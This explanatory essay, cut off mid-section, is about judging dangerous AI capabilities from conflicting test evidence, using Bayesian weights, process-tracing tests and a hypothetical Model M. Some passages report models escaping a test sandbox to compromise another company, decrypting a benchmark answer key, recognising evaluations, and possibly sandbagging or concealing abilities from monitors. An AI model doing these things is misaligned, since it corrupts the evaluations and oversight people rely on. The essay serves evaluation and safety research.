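# Comparing bodies of evidence about dangerous AI capabilities without numerical likelihoods

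## What is being weighed and why the likelihoods are missing

A dangerous capability is something an AI model can do that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, breaking into defended computer networks or doing AI research without people. Companies that build the most advanced models test for these capabilities before release. The results often conflict, and evaluators must still decide whether the model has the capability. Probability theory has a standard way to combine conflicting evidence, but it requires knowing how probable each result would be if the model had the capability and how probable it would be if the model lacked it. Hardly anyone can supply those figures for AI models, so evaluators have to compare the evidence for and against in some other way.

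### Capability thresholds

In practice, evaluators ask whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a described level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum's account of practice among large AI developers, companies write down in advance which abilities would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards, then test models for them. Some company frameworks tie particular safeguards to a threshold, while others call for reassessing the risk after mitigation.

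Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines its first threshold for chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) as the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and deploy them. A model reaches the second threshold, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce experts whose skills are now the main barrier to novel weapons. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet a further Anthropic threshold, for automated research. The threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It is also met if one year brings two years of AI progress at the baseline pace, and automation is plausibly behind a substantial part of the gain.

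"Significantly help" has no unit of measurement. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the test report that accompanies a release), Anthropic acknowledges that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether the model passes CB-1. Anthropic applies the CB-1 safeguards anyway, because Opus 5 is broadly more capable than earlier models that the company had already treated as passing.

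In November 2026, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met the research threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, it told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the card is about a single model and the prospectus is about the course of the company's research. Zinner quotes no probability for either statement.

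Developers may also act before they reach a verdict. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described stronger monitoring and security, citing "preliminary evidence" that the then unreleased Astra model might meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

### The kinds of indicator

An indicator is a piece of evidence about whether a model has a given capability. The easiest kind to collect is a benchmark score, which measures performance on a fixed set of questions or tasks. Anthropic recorded a score of 0.59 for Claude Opus 5 on a multiple-choice virology test with images, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts.

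Agent tasks require a model to work for longer and use tools. Anthropic ran one with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, in which the model receives RNA sequences with measurements of an undisclosed property, predicts the measurements for other sequences and designs new ones. Dyno had given the same challenge to 57 people from the leading edge of the American labour market for such work. Opus 5's average score was above the group's 75th percentile, but Anthropic describes the test as "necessary but insufficient" for showing that a model can design novel sequences.

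Human trials measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. They usually do this by comparing a group that has the model with one that doesn't. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a primer from a Washington think tank, reports two contrasting results. Non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage procedure.

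In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers to find out what help a model would give them. The Frontier Model Forum considers red-teaming and human trials slower than automated tests but better evidence about real-world risk.

Staff surveys ask a company's own researchers what the model could do in their jobs. METR, a non-profit evaluator, examined one such survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 had scored too near the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to provide much more information, so Anthropic based its verdict mainly on the answers of 16 employees. Estimates of how much the model raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, according to a passage of the system card quoted in the newsletter *The Memo* (2026).

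Incidents provide evidence that nobody planned to collect. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment, exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face. CSIS treats the episode as evidence about both capability and loss of control.

Any test result also depends on elicitation, the effort made to draw out a model's full ability. A low score can come from clumsy prompting, a refusal to answer, or sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by the model. The Frontier Model Forum advises evaluators to rule out these causes before they interpret a low score as a lack of ability.

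### The calculation with likelihoods in hand

Let $H$ be the claim that the model has the capability and $E$ an indicator. The likelihood $P(E\mid H)$ is the probability of the indicator if the model has the capability, and the likelihood $P(E\mid \neg H)$ is its probability if the model doesn't. The likelihood ratio is the first divided by the second. The odds on the claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. By Bayes' theorem, the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio.

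Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is the evidential weight. The statistician I. J. Good, in *Weight of Evidence* (1985), traces its practical use to Alan Turing's codebreaking in 1941. For several indicators, with $O$ for odds,

$$\log O(H\mid E_1,\dots,E_n)=\log O(H)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(E_i\mid H)}{P(E_i\mid \neg H)}.$$

The formula holds if the indicators are independent given $H$ and also independent given $\neg H$. In other words, once an evaluator knows whether the model has the capability, learning one result must not help them predict another.

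Turing measured this weight in decibans, as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Good estimates that one deciban, a likelihood ratio of about 5/4, is roughly the smallest weight that people can perceive.

Suppose an evaluator starts by giving a model one chance in five of being able to run a research project unaided. The prior odds are 1 to 4, or −6 decibans. Three independent results then arrive, with invented likelihoods:

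| Result | Probability if capable | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | Weight in decibans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completes a hard agent task | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10 | +10 |
| Scores high on a benchmark | 0.90 | 0.45 | 2 | +3 |
| Gives no speed-up in a human trial | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1/4 | −6 |

The weights add up to +7. Adding the prior of −6 gives +1 deciban, which is odds of 5 to 4 or a probability of about 0.56. Multiplying directly gives the same answer: 1/4 × 10 × 2 × 1/4 = 5/4.

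Completing the agent task is the strongest evidence, even though a capable model had only an even chance of doing it, because a model without the capability would almost never succeed. The high benchmark score is weak evidence because, although a capable model was nearly certain to reach it, almost half of the models without the capability would have reached it too. The weight of each result depends on the ratio of these two probabilities. Good argues that in court cases people can judge this ratio more easily than the probabilities themselves, which are often very small.

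Evidence can favour the wrong hypothesis even when the likelihoods are known exactly. When many small weights of evidence are added, their sum roughly follows a bell curve whose standard deviation, in decibans, is about three times the square root of the expected total. Turing found this result, which Good (2003) calls "perhaps the most terrifying theorem in mathematics" in *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence*. If a set of tests yields an average of 9 decibans for the true hypothesis, a likelihood ratio of 8, the standard deviation is also about 9, so the tests will favour the false hypothesis roughly one time in six.

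### Why the inputs are missing

A medical laboratory can find the likelihoods for a blood test by running it on patients whom a biopsy has shown to have the disease and on others shown not to have it. Evaluators of AI models have no comparable set of models independently confirmed to be able to help a novice build a weapon, and the direct way to create one would be to let novices try. Anthropic's list of models at CB-1 cannot be used as that set, because the company placed models there out of caution.

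Models confirmed to lack a dangerous capability are easier to find than models confirmed to have one. METR accepted that Opus 4.6 could not automate research partly because the public had used it for months without any credible report of it doing so. But most older models that proved harmless are weaker than the one under test, so their scores are a poor guide to how a model just short of the threshold would perform.

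"Lacks the capability" covers models ranging from those that nearly have it to those nowhere near it. A model that nearly has it may do well on a benchmark that a much weaker model fails, so $P(E\mid\neg H)$ depends on how much weight the evaluator gives to each kind. This range also makes it harder to justify adding up the evidence from separate tests, because the results aren't independent. Among models without the capability, a high score on one test suggests a stronger model, which is more likely to score high on the next. Good notes that independence usually requires simple hypotheses, which fix the probabilities of the results exactly, and neither $H$ nor $\neg H$ does this.

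The prior also depends on the choice of reference class. Good observes that an accused person's initial probability of guilt is far smaller if they are treated as a random inhabitant of the world than as a resident of the village where the crime took place. A new AI model likewise belongs to several classes, including all language models, this year's largest ones, and the successors of models that nearly reached the threshold for dangerous capabilities.

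Overlap between indicators is a separate trouble. Suppose that in the worked example the model also scores high on a second benchmark that reuses the tasks of the first. An evaluator who adds another 3 decibans reaches odds of 5 to 2, a probability of 0.71. Good gives the general rule for two items,

$$W(H:E_1\,\&\,E_2)=W(H:E_1)+W(H:E_2\mid E_1),$$

where $W$ is the weight of the evidence after the colon and the last term is the weight of the second item once the first is known. If the first score already guaranteed the second, that term is zero and the probability stays at 0.56. Between a full repeat and full independence somebody has to estimate the conditional weight, which is harder than estimating either weight alone; cutting out the overlap beforehand avoids some of that work.

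Indicators can also share a cause without sharing any tasks. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the models' behaviour in real settings harder to predict. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, that could shift a dozen results in the same direction, and an evaluator who treats those results as independent will be badly overconfident.

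People also disagree about what a test result means outside the test. Cybersecurity benchmarks typically consist of "capture the flag" puzzles, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that these reflect limited aspects of real attacks. Anthropic reports how well its models design DNA fragments that evade commercial screening, but says it is not confident that differences on the test carry over to comparable real tasks. The two human trials that CSIS describes raise the same problem. Someone who thinks written protocols are the hard part of recovering a virus will give the 4.7-fold result a large likelihood ratio, while someone who thinks the hard part is hands-on lab skill will put the ratio close to 1.

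Surveys are no better. METR doubts that staff can give calibrated answers about AI's effect on their own work, because developers misjudged it in METR's earlier controlled trials.

Even when a threshold is numerical, people can disagree about whether it has been crossed. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic estimated that its progress had sped up by less than the factor of 2 that its research threshold requires. METR, which had access to the unredacted text, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures and thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Zinner recounts that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking it had not. It was also unclear how much of the speed-up AI had caused.

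### Bounds, ranks and direction

One response is to estimate the missing likelihoods anyway and keep them open to correction. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026), which is about AI in ordinary business, proposes that an organisation act only when its confidence that the evidence warrants a decision exceeds a level set beforehand. The paper does not prescribe how to arrive at that confidence, which leaves room for estimated likelihoods and for other approaches. An evaluator without likelihoods usually has one of three poorer kinds of information to base it on.

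A bound confines a quantity to a range. In Anthropic's survey, the most reassuring answer available on whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". METR objected that this answer is compatible with any risk from 0 to 50%. Bounds on likelihood ratios also leave a range, and the range widens as the ratios are multiplied. If the agent task's ratio in the worked example lies anywhere from 4 to 20, the benchmark's from 1 to 4 and the human trial's from 1/8 to 1/2, then the same prior odds of 1 to 4 lead to final odds as low as 1 to 8 or as high as 10 to 1, which are probabilities of 0.11 and 0.91. Good dislikes such intervals because their ends are arbitrary and less credible than their middles. He would put a bell curve over each weight, with quartiles that the user judges, which is tidier but requires more numbers from people who already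 lack them.

A ranking gives an order without distances. Anthropic used a ranking to conclude that Opus 5 stays below CB-2. Mythos 5 was still the stronger model in that domain, and Anthropic had not placed it above the threshold either. Ranking models works well when a new model is weaker than one already judged safe, but it doesn't show how much stronger a new model is when it ranks higher. Evaluators can also rank indicators by grading each as strong, moderate or weak, without assigning numbers.

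Direction is the least informative of the three, because the evaluator knows only which side an indicator favours and cannot tell whether it is worth 1 deciban or 20. For example, METR suspected that the title and wording of Anthropic's survey nudged staff towards answers that made the model look less capable, but it had no estimate of how much.

### An invented case: Model M

Model M and the tests below are hypothetical. Evaluators are assessing the claim that Model M can complete a multi-day AI research project without human help. The indicators on each side of a claim make up a dossier. Here, the evaluators have three indicators for the claim and two against it.

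| Indicator | Side | Grade | What the evaluators found |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | For | Strong | M finished two of ten held-out projects (projects kept back from its training), though the evaluators cannot exclude a leak of solutions |
| F2 | For | Weak | M scored high on a public coding benchmark |
| F3 | For | Weak | M scored high on a second benchmark that reuses F2's tasks |
| A1 | Against | Moderate | In a controlled trial, staff who used M were no faster |
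| A2 | Against | Moderate | Experts rejected M's research reports |

Nobody can compute a likelihood ratio for F1, because that would require counting how many models known to be able to manage such projects finish two in ten, and nobody has a set of such models. The possible leak adds to the difficulty, because it could let a model without the capability get the same result. A1 counts against M, but a model that could run a project alone might still fail to speed up people who stop to check each step. F3 may add no evidence beyond F2.

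The grades narrow the possibilities but do not determine which side the evidence favours. Suppose F1 is worth 13 decibans in favour of the claim, F2 is worth 1 and F3 nothing, while A1 and A2 are worth 6 each against it. If the indicators are treated as independent, they favour the claim by 14 to 12. If F1 is instead worth 10 decibans, it is still clearly the strongest indicator, but the total is 12 to 11 against the claim.

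## Stating the claim and looking for a test that settles it

The verdict on Model M depended on how much weight the evaluators gave to its two finished projects, but some of their disagreement may be about what the claim means. Saying that M "can" complete a research project unaided may mean that it sometimes succeeds or that a company could rely on it to succeed. If M finishes two projects in ten, the claim is true in the first sense but not the second. And if the claim is only about work that M does alone, A1 hardly conflicts with F1.

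A public argument over Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, had the same defect. Anthropic considered the model so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth over $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics answered that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks, and that no catastrophe had followed GPT-5.5's launch. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence to determine whether Mythos was "a big leap".

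Whether Mythos was a leap depends on what it is compared with. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* (2026) reports estimates from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In February, AISI estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months. Both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" that pace. So Mythos was a leap over the trend but perhaps not over GPT-5.5, and each side had good evidence for its version of the claim.

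### The parts of a claim

To write a claim that people can weigh, evaluators need to specify the system, the user, the task, the success rate and the rival hypothesis.

Whether a claim about a model is true can depend on the model's version and how many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) it may use. AISI let Mythos Preview use up to 100 million tokens in each attempt at a simulated network attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that results were still improving at that limit, so a claim might be false at 10 million tokens and true at 200 million. The April version failed to complete a second simulation, called Cooling Tower. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of the same model, which AISI tested a month later, completed it in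 3 of 10 attempts.

The user matters because a skilled person can get more out of a model than a novice can. If the worry is about an inexperienced attacker, a test with expert-written prompts is evidence about a different claim. For this case, AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* recommends prompts that reflect a novice's limited experience, perhaps copied from recorded conversations between novices and AI systems.

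The description of the task tends to be the vaguest part of a capability claim. METR (2025), reviewing Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, describes the company's claim that Claude Opus 4 is "unreliable at highly-complex tasks", especially those that require more than tens of minutes of autonomous work. A reader can check the time limit but not "highly-complex". If Opus 4 had completed a two-hour task, one person could have called the claim refuted while another replied that the task wasn't complex enough.

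A change of wording can also make evidence irrelevant. In August 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The newsletter writer thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the new threshold covers only a model's ability to substitute for scarce human experts and leaves out other ways of producing such a weapon. Evidence that a model had opened up one of those other ways would therefore not count toward this threshold, though it would under a broader wording.

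Which dangers a model poses depends on its success rate. A 30% success rate is plenty for an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, since ten independent attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. The same rate is far too low for a company that wants to hand its research over to the model.

The rival hypothesis "M lacks the ability" is too broad, as the previous section explained, and it doesn't mention the leak, which is the alternative the evaluators have in mind when they doubt F1. Rival hypotheses can both be true, as the *2019 Addendum* to David Collier's 2011 article on process tracing (a method discussed below) points out. M might have copied one leaked solution and worked out the other project for itself. Evidence of a leak would then make F1 less useful without being evidence that M lacks the ability.

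A version of the claim with all these parts could read as follows.

> The release version of Model M has a coding environment, no internet access and 100 million tokens per attempt. A researcher gives it a one-page brief and does not intervene. M completes at least one in ten new AI research projects that would take a skilled person two to five days, to a standard that two independent reviewers accept.

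The rival claim is that M completes fewer than one in a hundred such projects if it has never had access to the solutions. The true rate could lie between the two, so the evaluators should agree beforehand what they will do in that case. AISI similarly aims to define in advance which results on its own tests would put a model above a capability threshold.

### Why success and failure carry different weight

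One verified success shows that a model has the ability under the test conditions, but a failure does not show that the model lacks it unless the evaluators made an adequate effort to draw it out and the model was trying.

Let $e$ be the probability that a model with the ability passes the test, which depends heavily on elicitation. Let $f$ be the probability that a model without the ability passes anyway, because of a leak, a lucky guess or a marking error. The likelihood ratio is

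$$\frac{e}{f}\ \text{ for a success, and }\ \frac{1-e}{1-f}\ \text{ for a failure.}$$

The next table holds $f$ at 0.01 and lets elicitation get worse. The figures are invented.

| Elicitation | $e$ | Weight of a success (decibans) | Weight of a failure (decibans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.9 | +19.5 | −10.0 |
| Middling | 0.5 | +17.0 | −3.0 |
| Poor | 0.2 | +13.0 | −0.9 |

With poor elicitation, a success is still strong evidence, but a failure provides almost none. The strength of a success depends mainly on $f$, which evaluators can keep low by guarding the answers and checking the work. For a failure to be informative, they have to get $e$ close to 1, and they seldom know how close it is.

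To raise a model's performance, AISI's staff rewrite prompts, adjust the model's settings, train it further on similar tasks, get around its safeguards and give it extra software tools. Even so, AISI wrote in its early lessons that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to reach the ceiling that a well-motivated attacker might reach. AISI wrote this before February 2025. Methods have advanced since then, but the models have too.

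The Cooling Tower simulation shows how hard a failure can be to interpret. It represents an attack on operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed in April, but AISI warned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck earlier, in the ordinary office network. A newer version succeeded in May. Since the model had changed, this doesn't prove that the April version could have succeeded with better elicitation, but it does mean that the April failure was grounds for reassurance for only about a month.

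Some important safety decisions still depend on models failing tests. The group MCNAIR examined Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.1 stays below the CB-2 threshold and concluded that the finding depends mostly on models failing to give strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance in red-teaming. Google DeepMind's argument that its models are unable to scheme similarly depends on the models failing tests.

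Successes need checking too, because everything above assumed a small $f$. BrowseComp is a benchmark that tests whether models can locate hard-to-find information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. The scores were correct but were weak evidence of the skill the benchmark measures, although decrypting the answer key is an impressive ability of another kind. Answers also leak in more ordinary ways, when papers, blog posts or code repositories put them online and a model comes across them while searching.

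Evaluators may also be wrong about their own test conditions. thezvi points to an Anthropic evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of old records. If a model can reach the internet when its evaluators think it can't, they will underestimate $f$. With $e$ at 0.5 and $f$ at 0.2, a success is worth 4 decibans instead of 17.

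### When the model recognises the test

A model might hold back if it detects that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers the dangers of its current models, lists as a limitation that this detection, called evaluation awareness, "may be more prevalent than we believe".

Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (2026), summarises Anthropic's reasoning. Models might recognise tests more consistently than researchers can detect, and might understand how they are monitored better than researchers think. A person could instruct a model to do worse on a dangerous-capability assessment, or the model could choose to, possibly to improve its chances of deployment or reduce the monitoring it will face. Anthropic is making its tests more realistic by building scenarios from real internal transcripts. It also wants to keep some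 lines of argument that don't depend on realistic tests, such as those based on monitoring models after deployment.

The effect of recognising a test depends on what the test is for. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* explains that a model may underperform in a capability test if it recognises that it is being tested. In a test of propensity, meaning what a model tends to do when it has the choice, it may act more honestly or cooperatively than it would in deployment. An evaluator who wants to know whether Model M can finish a research project should mainly worry about underperformance. But the BrowseComp cases show that recognising the test can also raise a model's score, if the model uses that knowledge to find the answers.

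The reasoning becomes circular when the capability in question is concealment. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities because, as thezvi recounts it, they do badly at hidden reasoning, at leaving things out of their written reasoning and at disguising their actions. Most of this evidence comes from evaluations, and a model that was good at concealment might well do badly in them on purpose. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of misaligned AI, also considers such tests weak, because models probably recognise them, evaluators may not have drawn out the models' full ability and the models could be sandbagging. Anthropic did raise its assessment of the overall risk from "very low" to "low", and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) notes that it did so because of uncertainty,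 not new evidence.

Outside reviewers had little chance to settle the matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they worked only from the report's internal version. That allowed them to check the argument, but not how hard anyone had tried to elicit a capability.

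Anthropic attempted a measurement for Mythos Preview by having another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read 1,000 test transcripts and grade each from 0 to 10 for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and similar signs. *Sandbagging*, by hugobowne, reports that the final model produced 403 of the transcripts, on non-biological tasks. The other 597, on biological tasks, came from a "helpful-only" variant, because the ordinary model is more likely to refuse biology questions. This method can catch refusals and clumsy sabotage, but the grader would have much less to find if a model quietly made a plausible mistake.

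In audits of behaviour, Anthropic also uses interpretability tools, which read some of a model's internal states, to judge whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that influence a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 did so in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema found almost nothing in the system card about the size or direction of the effect on the model's behaviour. These audits were not capability tests, so the 43% can't be carried over to $e$. The figure shows that recognition is common, but an evaluator still can't tell how far to discount a failed test.

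### Four tests from process tracing

Political scientists have long had to judge claims on a few pieces of evidence whose likelihoods are unknown. In process tracing, they reconstruct the causes of a single event, such as a war or a revolution, from documents, testimony and timing. Stephen Van Evera described four kinds of test for this work in 1997, and Andrew Bennett and David Collier developed them further. Each kind is defined by roughly how likely a claim is to pass if it is true and how likely it is to pass if it is false.

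A true claim is somewhat more likely than a false one to pass a straw-in-the-wind test, so either result is weak evidence. A true claim will almost certainly pass a hoop test, but a false one may well pass too, so failing nearly rules the claim out, while passing gives it little support. A false claim will almost never pass a smoking-gun test, but a true one may also fail, so passing nearly establishes the claim, while failing is only weak evidence against it. A true claim nearly always passes a doubly decisive test and a false one nearly always fails, so either result nearly settles whether the claim is true.

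Invented numbers make the differences easier to see:

| Test | Probability of passing if true | Probability of passing if false | Weight of passing (decibans) | Weight of failing (decibans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw-in-the-wind | 0.60 | 0.40 | +1.8 | −1.8 |
| Hoop | 0.99 | 0.50 | +3.0 | −17.0 |
| Smoking-gun | 0.50 | 0.01 | +17.0 | −3.0 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.99 | 0.01 | +20.0 | −20.0 |

The evaluator can use the tests without these numbers, knowing only that one probability is close to 0 or 1 and the other isn't. People can often defend that judgment even when they couldn't defend choosing 0.50 over 0.40.

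The smoking-gun row has the same probabilities as the middling row in the elicitation table. A hard task with well-guarded answers is a smoking-gun test of capability, so a success on it is much stronger evidence than a failure. Hoop tests for AI models are usually easier tasks that any model with the dangerous capability should manage. The Dyno sequence-design test is a hoop test, and Opus 5's good result on it doesn't rule out the claim about novel weapons but adds little support for it. Developers who look for a disqualifying weakness are hoping for a failed hoop test.

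Doubt about the test conditions can reduce either of these tests to a straw-in-the-wind test. If clumsy prompting makes capable models fail a hoop test four times in ten, a failure provides only 1 deciban of evidence against the claim, down from 17. According to BetterEvaluation, a guide for people who assess public programmes, even good smoking-gun evidence weakens the alternatives without definitively ruling them out, and doubly decisive evidence is rarely available in practice.

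An analyst weighing one smoking gun against several straws shouldn't simply count them. At the weights in the table, it takes ten independent straws to outweigh a smoking gun, since nine come to less than 16 decibans. Real straws often overlap, so it would usually take more. For some claims, no number of straws would be enough. For example, once witnesses have seen a model break into a certain kind of network, further failures can lower the estimate of how often it succeeds but can't show that it lacks the ability.

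### What the simulated network attack settled

The closest thing to a smoking gun in public evaluations of 2026 came from AISI. Its test "The Last Ones" simulates a corporate network that an attacker must complete 32 steps to take over, starting with reconnaissance. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

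AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems by itself, once somebody has given it access to the network and told it to attack. AISI tested the model on a simulated network that had no active defenders and lacked security tools that real companies often have. The test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack a well-defended system.

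The same three successes are different kinds of test for these two claims. For the claim about weakly defended networks, they are a smoking gun, because a model without that ability would hardly ever chain together 32 steps by luck. For the claim about well-defended networks, they are only a hoop test. A model that could beat active defenders would surely be able to beat an undefended network, but many models that can beat an undefended network would fail against a defended one. People who cited the result as proof that no company was safe were treating a hoop test as a smoking gun. It was also a mistake to dismiss the result because the network had no defenders, as sceptics did, since it still established that the model could attack weakly defended networks.

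Three successes and seven failures give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for the underlying success rate. According to Shah, the newer version finished in 6 of 10 attempts, which gives an interval of about 26% to 88%. These ranges overlap so much that the two scores alone don't show an improvement on this simulation. The first completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence of improvement.

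AISI also tested Mythos Preview on expert-level capture-the-flag puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025, and the model succeeded 73% of the time. These puzzles test skills in isolation, so even a high score would not have shown whether the model could link them into a long attack. AISI plans simulations with monitoring and real-time defenders, which could provide smoking-gun evidence for the harder claim. AISI also expects undefended networks to become too easy to distinguish the strongest models, so adding defenses would keep the tests useful.

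### Analysis of competing hypotheses

When no single test is decisive, an evaluator might still be able to eliminate some hypotheses. Richards Heuer, a veteran of the US Central Intelligence Agency, designed a procedure for this, the analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists all the reasonable hypotheses and all the significant evidence, then draws a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence. Each cell records whether the item is consistent with the hypothesis. The analyst removes items that fit every hypothesis equally well, because they can't help to choose between them. The analyst then favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, regardless of how much evidence supports it, and checks how far that choice depends on a few critical items.

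Heuer wanted to stop analysts from settling on a favourite hypothesis early and collecting support for it. Much of that support would have fitted the other hypotheses too.

For Model M, the matrix might have three columns.

| Indicator | M has the ability | M lacks it, and solutions leaked | M lacks it, and nothing leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1: finished two of ten projects | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
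| F2: high benchmark score | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| F3: high score on overlapping benchmark | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| A1: staff no faster | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| A2: experts rejected reports | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Items against | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The exercise shows that F2 and F3 fit all three hypotheses, so the evaluators can already stop arguing about the benchmarks.

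The bottom row is harder to defend. The leak hypothesis has no inconsistencies because it was built to fit the results, and nobody has found a leak. In a Bayesian calculation, such a hypothesis would start with a lower prior, but the matrix has no place for priors. "Nothing leaked" ranks above "M has the ability" because it has one inconsistency rather than two, but that one is with the strongest indicator in the case. "Inconsistent" is also too strong a word for A1, since a capable model could produce the same result.

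Ignoring supporting evidence also wastes information. Suppose two hypotheses have no evidence against them, and three independent results each had a probability of 0.9 under the first and 0.3 under the second. An analyst who counts only inconsistencies would call this a tie, although the likelihoods favour the first hypothesis by 27 to 1. Elimination is sound when each inconsistency is a failed hoop test, but unreliable when the inconsistencies are straw-in-the-wind evidence.

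Psychologists have tested the method on intelligence analysts, with discouraging results. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) found that analysts trained in the method did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favouring existing beliefs, was mixed, and it may have made judgements less consistent. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) found that trained analysts were better than colleagues who used no particular method at telling which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate.

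A defender can reasonably reply that analysts who skipped steps didn't give the method a fair trial, but a method that trained professionals don't follow has a problem anyway. Heuer also meant the matrix as an aid to thinking and left the conclusion to the analyst, so criticism of the bottom row applies more to mechanical counting than to his approach. A completed matrix also lets a colleague who disagrees point to the cell in dispute, such as the one that marks A1 as inconsistent with the claim, and a study of accuracy doesn't measure that benefit.

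### No decisive indicator for Model M

F1 is the only indicator that comes close to settling the claim about M. If the rival hypothesis holds and no solutions leaked, M would finish fewer than one project in a hundred, and its chance of finishing at least two out of ten would be below 0.5%. If a capable model would have an even chance of finishing at least two, F1 provides about 21 decibans or more of evidence for the claim, which makes it a smoking gun.

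The possible leak takes that away. Suppose the evaluators think that, allowing for leaks, a model without the ability would get this result 2.5% of the time. F1 is then worth 13 decibans. At 5%, it is worth 10. The verdict in the previous section flipped between those two values, so it can depend on whether the evaluators choose 2.5% or 5%, and nobody can judge the effect of a leak that finely.

F2 and F3 resemble hoop tests. A model that could run research projects would almost certainly do well on coding benchmarks, but so would many models that couldn't. Low scores might have ruled out the claim if the elicitation was good, but M passed.

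A1 is not a failed hoop test, because a capable model need not make staff faster, and the sharper claim is about work without people. A2 is more relevant because the claim includes a standard of quality. But if M needs to succeed only once in ten projects, a capable model will produce many reports that deserve rejection. The evaluators should find out whether the experts saw the reports on the two finished projects. If the experts rejected those reports, the main problem would be that the successes recorded in F1 were actually failures.

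A better test would be for the evaluators to write 30 new projects, keep them off any network that M can reach and have independent reviewers judge the results. A model that succeeds one time in ten would finish at least three of them with a probability of 59%, while one that succeeds one time in a hundred would do so with a probability of 0.3%. That result would therefore be a smoking gun, worth more than 22 decibans in favor of the claim. If M finished none, that would be worth about 12 decibans against the claim, as long as M was trying and the evaluators had elicited its full ability. The drawback is the time needed to confirm that the projects can be done, since a skilled person would take two to five days on each, or 60 to 150 working days in total.

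## Removing overlap and grading each indicator

Preparing and running 30 new projects would take months, and the evaluators may have to decide about Model M sooner. For now they have five indicators. Before they compare the two dossiers, they need to work out how many separate pieces of evidence each contains and how strong each piece is.

### How indicators come to share an error

Two indicators overlap when a single mistake could account for both. For example, if M was trained on the tasks that F2 and F3 share, both scores are too high.

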